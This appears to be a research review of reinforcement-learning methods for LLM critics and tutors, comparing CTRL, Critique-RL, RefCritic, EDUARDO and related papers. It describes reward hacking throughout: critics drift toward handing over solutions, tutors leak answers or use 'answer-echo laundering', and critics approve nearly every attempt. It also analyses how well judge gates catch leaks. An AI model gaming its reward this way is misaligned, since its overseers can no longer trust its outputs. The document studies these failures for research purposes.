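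In the same paper, critiques raised the score of immediate revisions by 2.78 points. As a control, the researchers swapped in critiques of other responses, and the gain fell to 0.55. Most of the gain therefore came from content specific to the response. A dictated fix is also specific to the response, so this control does not distinguish it from a diagnosis.

Testing on a held-out reviser doesn't stop a critic from leaking the answer, since any model can copy "10". It can even increase the incentive to leak, because a weak reviser may be able to copy an answer but not act on a diagnosis, which lowers d (success after a diagnosis) more than u (the rate of copying). Researchers also can't choose suitable revisers by solving ability alone, because Cupiał and colleagues found that models with similar first-attempt scores can differ greatly in how much they gain from feedback.

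*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) goes furthest in testing feedback on many readers. Five models each grade a student's work using the feedback, and the feedback's score depends on whichever model agrees least with human graders. This is meant to find feedback that a struggling student won't misunderstand. It is a sensible test of clarity, but it also favours statements that every model can copy, and the easiest one to copy would be the grade itself.

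Handing over corrections can work well across different revisers. The grammar critic from Chang and colleagues, whose critiques often dictate the correction, improved all four revisers they tried. Qwen2-7B's F0.5 score rose from 4.66 to 21.27, and even the score of a model already trained to correct grammar rose from 52.48 to 54.46.

### Critics that transfer and still hand over

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a small critic to advise an agent partway through a task, rewarding it based on whether the agent eventually succeeded. On questions that require combining evidence from several passages, the critic raised the success rates of three models it had not trained with by 9 to 13 percentage points. A version trained on Wikipedia searches also helped with customer service without further training, raising the success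 rate of one of the new models from 50.3% to 58.1% on retail tasks.

Some of this advice specifies the next action. In one retail example, the critic names the function to call and supplies the item number. In a web research example, it writes "Return the final answer" and gives the title of the paper the agent was looking for. The agent had already found that title, so the critic was mainly telling it to stop searching. The advice is useful, but its success with new models and new tasks doesn't show that it diagnoses errors.

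Polezhaev and colleagues found that, after a few hundred training steps on self-contained maths problems, the critic increasingly supplied solutions for the other model to follow. They attribute this to the incentive described earlier. The result is direct evidence that a solver-success reward can teach a critic to hand over solutions. They recommend the method for tasks in which the agent must still gather information, but add that using tools doesn't by itself prevent handover.

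A near-transfer test measures whether feedback on one problem helps with another. Testing a critic on new tasks also differs from this, because in these experiments the critic reads each new task and writes new advice, so it can hand over the solution every time.

Other critics transfer well without any reward for the solver's success. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained a critic on the work of two coding agents and tested it with six agents, five of them new. The critic raised the agents' resolution rates on software issues by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. It learned by imitating a stronger model told to give only high-level guidance, and from pairs of critiques that a judge had ranked for correctness and clarity. Nothing in this training rewarded the critic for doing the agent's work, although a judge that favors clear instructions may still rank a dictated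 plan above a bare diagnosis.

### CTRL's critic and GPT-4o

Xie and colleagues trained CTRL's critic with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser, then paired the critic with GPT-4o, a stronger coding model. The table shows GPT-4o's results on CodeContests. "Repaired" and "broken" are again shares of all problems.

| Critic | Repaired in one round | Broken in one round | Score after one round | Score after five rounds |
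|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.61% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 3.52% | 3.88% | 20.24% | 19.52% |
| GPT-4o | 2.30% | 1.94% | 20.97% | 20.61% |
| CTRL | 4.97% | 2.55% | 23.03% | 25.45% |

After one round, GPT-4o gained 2.4 points, compared with 3.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder. But GPT-4o started with more correct programs, so it had fewer to repair and more to break. With CTRL's feedback, GPT-4o repaired 6.3% of its wrong programs and broke 12.4% of its correct ones, while Qwen2.5-Coder repaired 5.1% and broke 10.8%. By these rates, the feedback worked about as well for the new reviser as for the old one.

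So on this benchmark, the critic had learned more than phrases that happen to trigger good revisions in Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT-4o also probably didn't improve by copying programs from the critic, because the critic could rarely have solved a problem that GPT-4o had failed.

Dictated methods remain a good explanation for the critic's gains. The advice to use a union-find structure would help any competent programmer, and a stronger one is more likely to implement it correctly. About half of the trained critic's advantage over the untrained one came from breaking fewer correct programs, which requires neither a diagnosis nor a fix. Xie and colleagues could learn more by giving GPT-4o the critic's analysis and its suggestions separately. If the suggestions alone did as well as the full critique, the diagnosis would have contributed little.

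The result is also weaker on other problems. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 32.32% without feedback, 33.39% with the trained critic and 35.36% with the untrained one. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser, the scores were 33.21% with the trained critic and 32.14% with the untrained one. Training may therefore have fitted the critic partly to its own reviser, though differences of one or two points are weak evidence. *Critique-RL* also reports smaller gains with a large reviser (72 billion parameters, paired with a 7-billion-parameter critic) than with small ones.

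### How EDUARDO tests a tutor

Macina and colleagues combine a near-transfer test with masking in EDUARDO, their method for training tutors. TutorRL tests the student on the problem it has just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view. EDUARDO works as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites a maths problem with new numbers or a new story but the same solution structure. It then solves the variant without seeing the intended answer, and Macina and colleagues keep the variant only if the two answers match.
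2. The student, the same frozen model as in TutorRL, tries the variant 16 times before any teaching. The researchers reject variants that it solves more than 75% of the time, or whose difficulty is far from the original's. This left 8,671 pairs.
3. The tutor and student discuss the original problem for up to 22 turns. The tutor doesn't see the reference answer.
4. The software replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)". The student sees its own messages and tries the variant another 16 times.
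5. The software calculates how much the student improved, and a judge model decides whether the conversation meets two conditions.

In one pair, the original problem is to find m² − 2m + 1, where m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. Since m² − 2m equals 7, the answer is 8. The variant is to find r² − 5r + 10, where r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, and the answer is 14. Remembering "8" does not help a student with the variant, but a student that has written down the substitution can use it again.

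The measure of improvement is the *normalised gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The student solved this variant in 6 of 16 attempts before teaching, a rate of 0.375, which left 0.625 to gain. If it solved 10 of 16 afterwards, its rate would rise by 0.25, and the gain would be 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4. A rise from 11 to 13 would also count as 0.4, because it closes the same share of the gap to 16. If the student gets worse, the gain is the difference between the two rates. The software reduces positive gains when the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

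The two conditions are *gates*, yes-or-no tests that the conversation must pass to earn a positive reward. If it fails either one, the reward is −0.2, however much the student improved. Qwen3.6-27B judges each gate three times, and the majority decides. The judge receives the problem, the correct answer and the conversation, but not the tutor's private reasoning.

Under the rules described earlier, the no-handover gate forbids the tutor from naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, leaving the student only arithmetic, or stating the final answer, even inside a question, before the student has written it. The judge must quote the offending message. The tutor may ask guiding questions, narrow the possibilities, demonstrate a method on a different example, or name a method after the student has made an attempt.

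The correctness gate rejects conversations that contain false statements, wrong corrections, garbled output or student errors the tutor never addresses, and those in which the tutor doesn't try to teach. It also bans tutors from asking the student to repeat what the tutor has supplied. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development and call it "answer-echo laundering". Masking hides the tutor's messages but keeps the student's, so anything the student repeats survives. Repeating a method still helps on the new problem, even though repeating the old answer doesn't.

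### Why telling survived

Macina and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter tutors with one part missing at a time to see what each part does, then tested them on 494 new problems with the same masked test. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the leaks. The last column shows how often a scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded lesson.

| Tutor | Gain on the variant | Conversations that leak | Preferred to the teacher |
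|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem in training | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Untrained | +0.10 (unreliable) | 17% (unreliable) | 30% |

The tutor trained without gates could gain nothing from stating an answer, because the student was tested on a new problem and couldn't see the tutor's words. Yet it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and its students improved about as much as students whose tutor was trained with the full method. Macina and colleagues conclude that removing the reward for telling isn't enough, because training doesn't remove a behavior that carries no penalty.

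This follows from scoring conversations against one another. If telling and guiding produce equal gains on average, the comparison favours neither, so a tutor that began by telling has no incentive to stop. The gates create a difference by making telling score worse.

Even with the gates in place, testing on the original problem instead of a new one raised the leak rate from 31% to 47%. This was probably because the tutor could again benefit from leaking the answer if the student wrote it down and the judge missed the leak.

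The gain measures teaching only roughly. The untrained tutor sent empty messages 70% of the time, because its private reasoning used up the space, and its students still gained 0.10. Tutors that leaked in 83% to 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Students apparently benefit just from working on a related problem and seeing their own notes, so a tutor can get part of the reward without teaching much.

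Empty messages also can't leak the answer, so the untrained tutor's 17% leak rate doesn't show how often it would have told students the answer if it had replied normally. Without that starting rate, we can't tell from the experiment whether training without gates preserved an existing tendency to tell or strengthened it. A strong initial tendency is plausible, because other untrained models in the study leaked in over 90% of conversations.

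The tutor trained without masking has a similar problem. It sent empty messages 27% of the time, and 40% of its conversations ended early because they ran out of space. Its 13% leak rate is therefore weak evidence about whether masking helps.

All these comparisons use one model size and one training run per version. The confidence intervals for the three reliable leak rates don't overlap, but they reflect variation between test problems, not between training runs. Macina and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a tutor trained with one simulated student may adapt to that student's failures. They suggest training with a varied group of students, which would combine the protection of held-out revisers with that of new problems.

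The gates did not stop every leak either. The full method's leak rate was 31%, far above the 5% to 7% of the best general models. The 27-billion-parameter EDUARDO tutor leaked in 9% of conversations, the same as before training, while a 14-billion-parameter model's leak rate fell from 98% to 32%.

### Could the same test train a critic?

The near-transfer test can miss good feedback because a critic often has to help fix the current solution, not prepare the reviser for the next problem as a tutor would. Suppose the solver had set up the handshake problem correctly as 5 × 4 / 2 but miscalculated and answered 12. The critic should point out the arithmetic error, but doing so wouldn't improve the reviser's answer to the same problem with seven people, because the reviser would probably do the new arithmetic correctly anyway.

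A researcher could avoid this by putting the same mistake into an attempt at the new problem. The reviser would read the feedback on the five-person attempt, then correct an attempt that answers 42 for seven people. "You counted every handshake twice" would help, while "the answer is 10" would not. But "Divide your total by two" would also help, so the test would still not distinguish a diagnosis from a dictated fix.

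New variants do even less to remove the incentive when the solution is a program. Changing the string or k in the substring problem doesn't help, because a correct program accepts any string and any k. A variant would need a different task, such as counting the substrings of a word that have at most k vowels or at most k consonants. Even then, a reviser that had received the complete program for zeros and ones would only need to change how it classifies each character.

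Masking would add little for a critic that writes one message, because the reviser writes its revision before the tester hides the critique and can copy the entire solution into that revision. EDUARDO reduces this problem by banning dictated speech, but a critique is meant to change what the reviser writes.

The gates are easier to transfer to critics, since a judge can read a single critique. However, the rule against naming a method applies only before the student has made an attempt, and a critic always has an attempt to read, so "Subtract the overlap" might pass. Strict gates may also discourage explanation. In a separate test, explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of the largest EDUARDO tutor's teaching moves, while asking for justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. That may suit a tutor, which can wait for a reply, but a critic with one message needs to explain the error.

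Gates also have to work harder if the critic's reward still depends on repairing the original solution. Take the critic that succeeds every time by leaking and a third of the time by diagnosing. If the judge catches a share p of leaks and never raises a false alarm, leaking earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.2) = 1 − 1.2p

This falls below one third only when the judge catches more than 56% of leaks. If leaking and diagnosing were equally successful, as telling and guiding roughly were in EDUARDO, any catch rate above zero would be enough. Kadir's panel of models caught only about a tenth of the leaks that people saw, so a judge might not catch more than 56%.

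Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a test that keeps the original problem. Their hint writer sees a failed attempt and a reference solution, much like a critic, and trains alongside the model it helps. They measure *hint reliance*, which compares how probable a correct solution is with and without the hint:

reliance = log P(solution, given the problem and hint) − log P(solution, given the problem)

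Low reliance means the model could plausibly have written the solution without the hint. "Try factoring the left-hand side" should score lower than a hint that writes out the factors. Xia and colleagues prove that the success rate without the hint is at least the success rate with it multiplied by e^(−r), where r is the average reliance of correct solutions. If the model succeeds 90% of the time with the hint and r is 1, it would succeed at least 33% of the time without it.

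Their reward favours low reliance and hints that lead to a mixture of right and wrong attempts, which the model can learn from. A hint that makes every attempt succeed earns nothing, so a perfect leak has no advantage. But this reward would be a strange choice for a critic whose user wants a correct solution every time.

Low reliance is also a poor test of whether feedback diagnoses the error on hard problems. If a reviser solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 90% of the time with feedback, the same result implies an average reliance of at least ln(90) ≈ 4.5, whether the feedback explained the error or dictated the fix. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the solution, so a leaked answer can barely raise the score. A leak like the "12" in the earlier example adds 6.2 to the reliance, but only about 0.02 per token in a 300-token solution. They therefore also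 disqualify any hint that leaks the final answer or a key intermediate calculation, which again requires a way to detect leaks.

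## What does a critic learn when the safeguards fail?

When formats, penalties and new tests don't prevent handover, a critic can raise its solver-success reward in several ways. Four hypotheses cover most of what it might learn:

- to solve the problem itself and pass on the result, as a second solver
- to prescribe standard methods
- to judge when to urge a change and when to urge restraint
- to diagnose errors after all

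A critic can do all four, and the mix probably varies between tasks. The maths critic trained by Polezhaev and colleagues drifted towards the first, while two of CTRL's three published critiques prescribe a method. The hypotheses predict different results in three situations.

| What the critic learns | Problems it can't solve | Stronger solvers | Locating the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| To solve the problem | No gain, and wrong answers may do harm | Little gain | Improves only where its own solution is right |
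| To prescribe methods | Gain where it can name a method but not carry it out | Gain if the solver overlooked the method | No improvement |
| To urge change or restraint | Gain limited to what the solver can reach by retrying | Depends on how well it judges the solver's work | Better verdicts but no better location |
| To diagnose errors | Gain wherever it can recognise a faulty step | Gain on mistakes it can recognise | Improves, even on problems it can't solve |

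A critic that solves the problem itself can locate an error by finding where its solution diverges from the attempt. A good location score is therefore strong evidence of diagnosis only on problems the critic can't solve.

### Three rewards that failed

*Critique-RL* examines what a critic learns when it is rewarded only for the solver's success. In a first experiment, a 3-billion-parameter critic advised a frozen reviser on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The paper compares three rewards, each based on whether the answer was correct before and after revision.

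| Reward | Wrong to right | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Too cautious |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Too cautious |
| Weighted towards repairs | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Too aggressive |

With the first two rewards, the critic learned to protect correct answers but became little better at getting wrong ones fixed. With the third, it got more wrong answers fixed but did not effectively reduce the damage to correct ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

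A simple calculation shows why the rewards could have these effects. Suppose the critic is unsure about an attempt that has a probability p of being correct. Urging a change repairs a wrong attempt with probability f and breaks a correct one with probability b. Urging restraint leaves the answer as it is. Under the first two rewards, urging a change pays when

(1 − p) × f > p × b

Under the third, breaking a correct answer costs only 0.2, so urging a change pays when

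(1 − p) × f > 0.2 × p × b

If p = 0.66, f = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the left side is 0.102. The right side is 0.132 for the first two rewards and 0.026 for the third. The same uncertain critic should therefore advise against changes under the first two rewards and in favor of them under the third. This can increase its reward without it understanding any of the errors, as the third hypothesis predicts.

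### Training the verdict first

The remedy in *Critique-RL* has two stages:

1. The critic judges each step and the final answer. It earns 1 if its verdict on the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The reviser plays no part.
2. The critic earns the final-correctness reward plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict. A further penalty discourages it from drifting away from the critic that the first stage produced.

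With 7-billion-parameter models, the two-stage critic raised accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4% on MATH and from 75.7% to 87.7% on GSM8K, but only from 63.4% to 65.8% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Gains averaged 9.02 percentage points on these three sets, which resemble the training data, and 5.70 points on two others.

These gains are relative to having no critic. When the researchers applied CTRL's method, which rewards only the solver's success, to the same maths problems, the average gains were about 5.1 points on familiar problems and 3.3 on unfamiliar ones. The two-stage method's gains were about 3.9 and 2.5 points larger, respectively. On MATH, the two-stage critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for CTRL's method.

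Better verdicts explain only part of the two-stage critic's advantage. In another test, a verifier determined whether each attempt was right, so the critic only had to give useful feedback. Accuracy on MATH was 63.1% with the two-stage critic, 57.6% with CTRL's method and 55.7% with a critic trained only by imitation. The two-stage critic must therefore also have learned to write more useful feedback about wrong attempts.

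That feedback could still hand over solutions, since neither stage penalises leaks. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of a sample of 600 critiques as high quality, but all 600 had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a judge asked about quality may also approve of a critique that supplies a correct, complete fix. A leak rate for the same critiques would have been more informative.

### Stronger solvers and harder problems

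*Critique-RL* also pairs its 7-billion-parameter critics with two other solvers: a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The tests are MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and TheoremQA, whose questions require theorems from mathematics, science and finance. Gains are in percentage points.

| Solver and test | First attempts correct | Correct verdicts, CTRL's method | Gain, CTRL's method | Correct verdicts, two-stage | Gain, two-stage |
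|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, MATH-500 | 79.1% | 79.4% | 0.3 | 89.2% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 72B, TheoremQA | 21.4% | 21.1% | 0.1 | 46.6% | 2.1 |
| Reasoning model, MATH-500 | 84.6% | 84.8% | 1.2 | 93.0% | 2.0 |
| Reasoning model, TheoremQA | 21.6% | 21.3% | 7.4 | 51.1% | 8.8 |

In every row, the verdict accuracy of CTRL's method nearly equals the share of first attempts that were correct, which is the score a critic would get by approving everything. The solver-success reward seems to have produced a critic that rarely objected to these solvers' attempts, even when nearly four-fifths of them were wrong.

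This casts doubt on the largest gain in the table. The reasoning model improved by 7.4 points on TheoremQA with a critic that had apparently approved almost everything, and by 8.1 points with the imitation critic, which was nearly as uncritical. Most of the improvement probably came from giving the solver a second attempt.

Results on the AIME competition don't support the diagnosis hypothesis either. The solver got only 6.7% of the 2025 problems right at first and 8.5% after the two-stage critic's feedback. On problems this hard, the critic usually failed to notice errors. Its verdicts were right 30.1% of the time, while calling every attempt wrong would have been right 93.3% of the time.

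Retrying can account for a large part of other gains too. Cupiał and colleagues let students make up to ten attempts, with or without feedback from a teacher. On olympiad mathematics, students gained 20.7 points without feedback and 36.9 points with the best available teacher for each student. On the other three kinds of task, retrying alone produced 43% to 51% of the gain with the best teacher. A critic's gain should therefore be compared with the gain from telling the student to try again.

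### How CTRL's verdicts changed

Xie and colleagues scored their programming critic's verdicts with F1, separately for programs that passed the tests and programs that failed. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores.

| Critic | Passed programs | Failed programs | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 88.21 | 34.16 | 61.19 |
| After imitation | 95.54 | 41.26 | 68.55 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.19 | 45.02 | 69.10 |

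Almost all the improvement came from imitating example critiques that were based on the results of running the programs. Reinforcement learning added only 0.55 points, with a gain on failed programs and a loss on passed ones. But it also led the reviser to break far fewer correct programs.

The headings for passed and failed programs may be swapped. Only about 8% of first attempts on CodeContests pass. With that mix, a critic that scored 93 on passed programs would make so few mistakes that it would score above 99 on failed ones. If the headings are swapped, reinforcement learning made the critic better at recognising correct programs, which would help explain why the reviser broke fewer of them. If the headings are right, the test must have used a different mix of programs. The critic may then have learned to write less damaging feedback on correct programs, even though its verdicts on them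 got slightly worse.

Knowing which programs are correct helps a critic even without training. When Xie and colleagues showed the untrained critic the test results, its feedback broke no correct programs and raised the score as much as the trained critic's feedback did without those results.

### RefCritic's two rewards

*RefCritic* provides the best evidence that a critic can learn to locate errors. Its main critic and the solver it advises both start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The critic first imitates about 10,000 critiques by a stronger reasoning model. Rules remove examples that give wrong verdicts, violate the instructions or risk leaking the solution.

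Reinforcement learning then uses two rewards:

- The *verdict reward* is 1 if the critic correctly judges the attempt and 0 otherwise.
- The *revision reward* is the share of eight revisions that are correct. The critic can earn it only if the attempt was wrong and the critic called it wrong.

The critic trains for 600 steps with the verdict reward alone, then for 300 steps with both rewards. As a control, the researchers also continued training with only the verdict reward. The table shows the solver's accuracy on AIME and OlympiadBench problems after one round of feedback.

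| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then the verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |
| Control: verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |

On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 6.2 points, from 15.0% to 21.2%. The control gained 4.6 of those points with the verdict reward alone, so the revision reward added the other 1.6. The results on the other two sets are similar. For a second critic, based on a reasoning model, adding the revision reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered it on the other two sets.

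Most of the gain therefore came from a reward that gives no credit for leaking the answer. This doesn't prove that the critic stopped handing over solutions, since EDUARDO's tutors kept doing so after they were no longer rewarded for it. Better verdicts also help directly, because the solver revises an attempt only when the critic marks it wrong.

### Finding the faulty step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first faulty step in a maths solution, or recognise that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on solutions with and without errors, so a critic can't do well by always reporting an error or never reporting one.

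The Qwen-based critic in *RefCritic* averaged 68.0 across four sets of problems, compared with 49.7 for the model it started from. The critic based on a reasoning model scored 77.1, up from 68.8. Neither had trained on labels for individual steps. Both scored higher than DeepCritic, an earlier critic (65.6).

These results show that the trained critics can locate errors, but they don't show which part of the training produced this ability. The paper compares only the finished critics with their starting models, so the improvement could come from imitation, the verdict reward, the revision reward or a combination. The verdict reward seems the most likely main cause, because it accounts for most of the gain in accuracy after revision and because finding a faulty step is a good way to reach the right verdict. Testing the critic on ProcessBench after each stage would show where the improvement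 comes from.

Part of the Qwen critic's improvement may come from learning to reason at length. Its average output grew about sevenfold during reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with no critic training scored 67.5, almost the same as the finished 14-billion-parameter critic. The other critic's 8.3-point improvement is better evidence of a new skill, since that critic started from a model that already reasoned at length.

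The test also doesn't show whether the reviser received the diagnosis. A separate model read each critique to identify which step the critic considered wrong. If the critique included the critic's long reasoning, which the reviser never sees, the diagnosis could have appeared only there, and the comment sent to the reviser could have contained only a fix.

### Can a critic diagnose what it can't solve?

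One experiment suggests that recognising errors and solving problems are partly separate abilities. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* took 85 wrong solutions by a student model to problems that a teacher model could usually solve. The teacher continued each solution from different points, 16 times from each point. It succeeded 82% of the time when given only the problem, but 29% when also given most of the faulty solution. Half of its failures in the latter case ended in the student's wrong answer.

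The teacher's ability to identify errors did not decline in the same way. When asked to list the errors without seeing the reference answer, it was correct on 73% of those it listed at points where it could continue successfully less than a fifth of the time, and on 74% at points where it nearly always succeeded.

So a model may recognise an error that would mislead it if it were continuing the solution. But the teacher could usually solve these problems from scratch, so it might have found the errors by comparing the attempt with its own solution. The experiment also measured how many of the errors the teacher listed were real, but not how many it missed.

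Cupiał and colleagues found that solving ability only partly predicted teaching ability. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.21 to 0.56 across the four kinds of task. In 29% to 41% of comparable pairs, the weaker solver was the better teacher. This would be surprising if teachers mostly passed on their own solutions. But these were untrained models told not to give the answer, so the result is better evidence of what a critic can do before training than of what it learns from the reward.

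### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

The most direct test is to delete parts of a critique and see how much of the gain remains. For the earlier handshake problem, a critique might be "You counted every handshake twice. Divide your total by two. The answer is 10." A researcher could give the reviser four versions:

1. the complete critique
2. the critique without the stated answer
3. the explanation alone
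4. a message that the attempt is wrong and the reviser should try again

If success falls sharply between the first and second versions, the reviser was relying on the stated answer. A fall between the second and third suggests that it needed the dictated fix. If the third does no better than the fourth, the diagnosis added nothing. Researchers should also include attempts that were already correct, each with a message to leave it alone, to measure the benefit of not changing correct work.

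*In-Place Feedback* (2025) already describes a procedure for this, which scans each message and masks any passage that reveals the correct answer. The masked feedback in *Feedback Friction* resembles the second version more than the third, because it keeps the solution steps.

CriticOPD comes closest to a deletion test. It compared different kinds of feedback and found that removing the answer did little harm to the student's accuracy on new problems after further training. But it did not measure whether the revision itself succeeded, and its critic had not been trained with a reward for the solver's success.

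Researchers can also replace the critique instead of deleting parts of it. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) built three training sets with the same attempts and corrected answers. One had relevant critiques, another had critiques of unrelated problems, and the third had a fixed message that the answer was wrong. Models trained on the three sets scored between 85.5% and 85.7% on GSM8K. These scores are weak evidence about the value of the critiques, because the base model already scored 85.3% and had almost no room to improve.

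A critic that states the answer may leave out an explanation it could have given. Deleting the answer from its critique therefore shows what the reviser used, but not everything the critic could have explained.

In a second test, the researcher plants a wrong answer in the handshake critique by changing "10" to "15" and leaves the explanation alone. A reviser that copies will answer 15, while one that follows the explanation will answer 10. The share of revisions that give the planted answer estimates the copying rate, u. Repeating the test with critiques from before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the critic had learned wording that made the frozen reviser more likely to copy. The papers on CTRL, *Critique-RL* and *RefCritic* report no such test, and perhaps nobody has run it on a critic trained with a solver-success reward.

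The third test scores error location, as ProcessBench does, with two changes. The scorer should read only the text that the reviser receives, and should report results separately for problems the critic can and can't solve alone. A critic that improves only on problems it can solve may be comparing the attempt with its own solution. It would also help to add Tang and colleagues' check, in which a model looks for critiques that identify an error but then bypass it and supply a new solution. Such a critique could get full marks for location even though the reviser only needs to copy the solution.

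## When is it right for a critic to give the fix?

If a user only wants a correct program and the critic already has one, handing it over takes less computation than making the reviser work out the repair from a diagnosis, and it avoids another chance to fail. For this user, rewarding the critic when the solver succeeds creates the right incentive.

A critic can also withhold too much. The preliminary experiment in *RefCritic* showed that feedback may barely help if it locates errors without offering guidance. When Chang and colleagues told their grammar reviser only that its correction was wrong, it caught slightly more errors but made many more bad changes.

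People also struggle with vague feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a trial in a large undergraduate course, where the AI had to avoid revealing answers. Its suggestions could be too generic for students who were nearly right, such as those who had used an imprecise version of a term. One teaching assistant added the question "What kind of substitutes are they?", which points the student towards the missing term without supplying it. Vague feedback can therefore sometimes be made more specific without giving the whole fix.

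### Removing the fix from a critique

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, measured what critiques lose when the fix is removed. A model drafts a detailed caption for a video, and a trained expert writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to correct it. The model revises the caption, and the expert amends the critique until the caption is fully accurate. This forces the critiques to be accurate, complete and constructive.

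The researchers then had language models damage the experts' critiques in one way at a time. If an expert had pointed out that a man's clothes were black, not white, changing "black" to "blue" made the critique inaccurate, while saying only that they weren't white removed the fix. Deleting a correction made a critique incomplete.

They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles video and text, on each version. The table shows how closely its captions and critiques matched the experts' wording, and how often it chose a corrected caption over the draft (chance is 50%).

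| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Preferred the corrected caption | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Experts' critiques before a second quality check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Correction missing | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False statement added or substituted | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

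Removing the fix lowered the caption score by 4.8 points. The same model scored 12.0 when trained on captions alone, without critiques or preference labels. Removing the fix therefore eliminated more than three-quarters of the benefit of the extra training data.

Some of that loss comes from how the researchers removed the fixes. If a critique contained only suggestions, they had it replaced with a statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits. That made the critique false, and training on it would teach the model to approve faulty captions. Cen and colleagues don't report how many critiques this affected. The critique score would also have fallen even if fixes were useless, because the expert critiques used for comparison still contained them. All three scores measure a model after training, so they don't show how much a fix helps a reviser correct a given caption.

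Accuracy seems to matter more than including a fix. Critiques with a false statement did worse on all three measures than accurate critiques without fixes. Gemini's critiques did too, even though Gemini had the video and was told to give specific, actionable suggestions.

In captioning, diagnosing an error is also nearly the same as correcting it. If a caption gets the colour of a man's clothes wrong, there is usually no faulty reasoning to explain, so the useful feedback is the right colour. In the substring program, however, a critic can explain the double count and leave the repair to the reviser. The captioning experiment is therefore better evidence that critics should state missing facts than that they should dictate repairs to code or mathematics.

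Cen and colleagues also estimated that nearly half of the critiques in an OpenAI dataset, and 90% of those in a video question-answering dataset, were not constructive. Some are useless, such as "Green description error" about a Christmas tree. But they counted a critique as constructive only if an editor could use it to improve the answer without going back to the source. A request to add the African Union's response to a summary fails this test, although an editor with the article could act on it immediately.

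### Advice that does the task

Asawa and colleagues trained small advisors to steer black-box models, whose weights developers can't change. They used GRPO to reward the advisor based on the black-box model's final output, and they didn't restrict the form of the advice. In one version, the advisor reads a first attempt before writing its advice, which makes it a critic.

They used this version for tax calculations. GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time on its own, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The advisor learned something useful from the reward, but the drop with the untrained advisor shows that bad advice can make the model less accurate than no advice.

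The sample advice varies in how much of the task it does. In a software example, the untrained advisor wrote a plan for repairing a faulty property called `statistics` and included sample code. The trained advisor gave only a command to search the code for that word, which dictated the next action but revealed less of the repair. An advisor in this setting can add advice every five steps, so it doesn't have to give the whole solution at once.

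In another example, the task was to review *Frankenstein* for a user who wanted ten words. The untrained advisor recommended 500 to 600 words. The trained advisor recommended about eight to ten and added an example: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." The example is a finished review that the other model could copy. It has eleven words, so it would earn 1 / (1 + 1/10) ≈ 0.91 out of a possible 1.

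When a user wanted 1,000 words about *Titanic*, the trained advisor specified the length and topics but left the writing to the other model. The advisor's prompt limited its advice to three or four sentences, too few for a full review.

Asawa and colleagues present the finished review as evidence that the advisor discovered the user's hidden preference, not as a fault. They describe trained advice more generally as "clear and actionable". This is reasonable for their purpose, because the user wants a suitable review and it makes little difference which model wrote it.

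### The assistance dilemma

The choice is harder when the recipient must later work without help. The term *assistance dilemma* comes from research on Cognitive Tutors, computer programs that give feedback on each step, respond to common errors and offer hints on request. The dilemma is how much information to give students and how much to withhold so that they learn the most.

Whether a critic should give the fix depends on the situation. Immediate feedback on each step can save even excellent students time, but it also stops them from seeing the later consequences of a mistake. The researchers who named the dilemma considered the right balance an open problem and called for more evidence on when to give information and when to withhold it.

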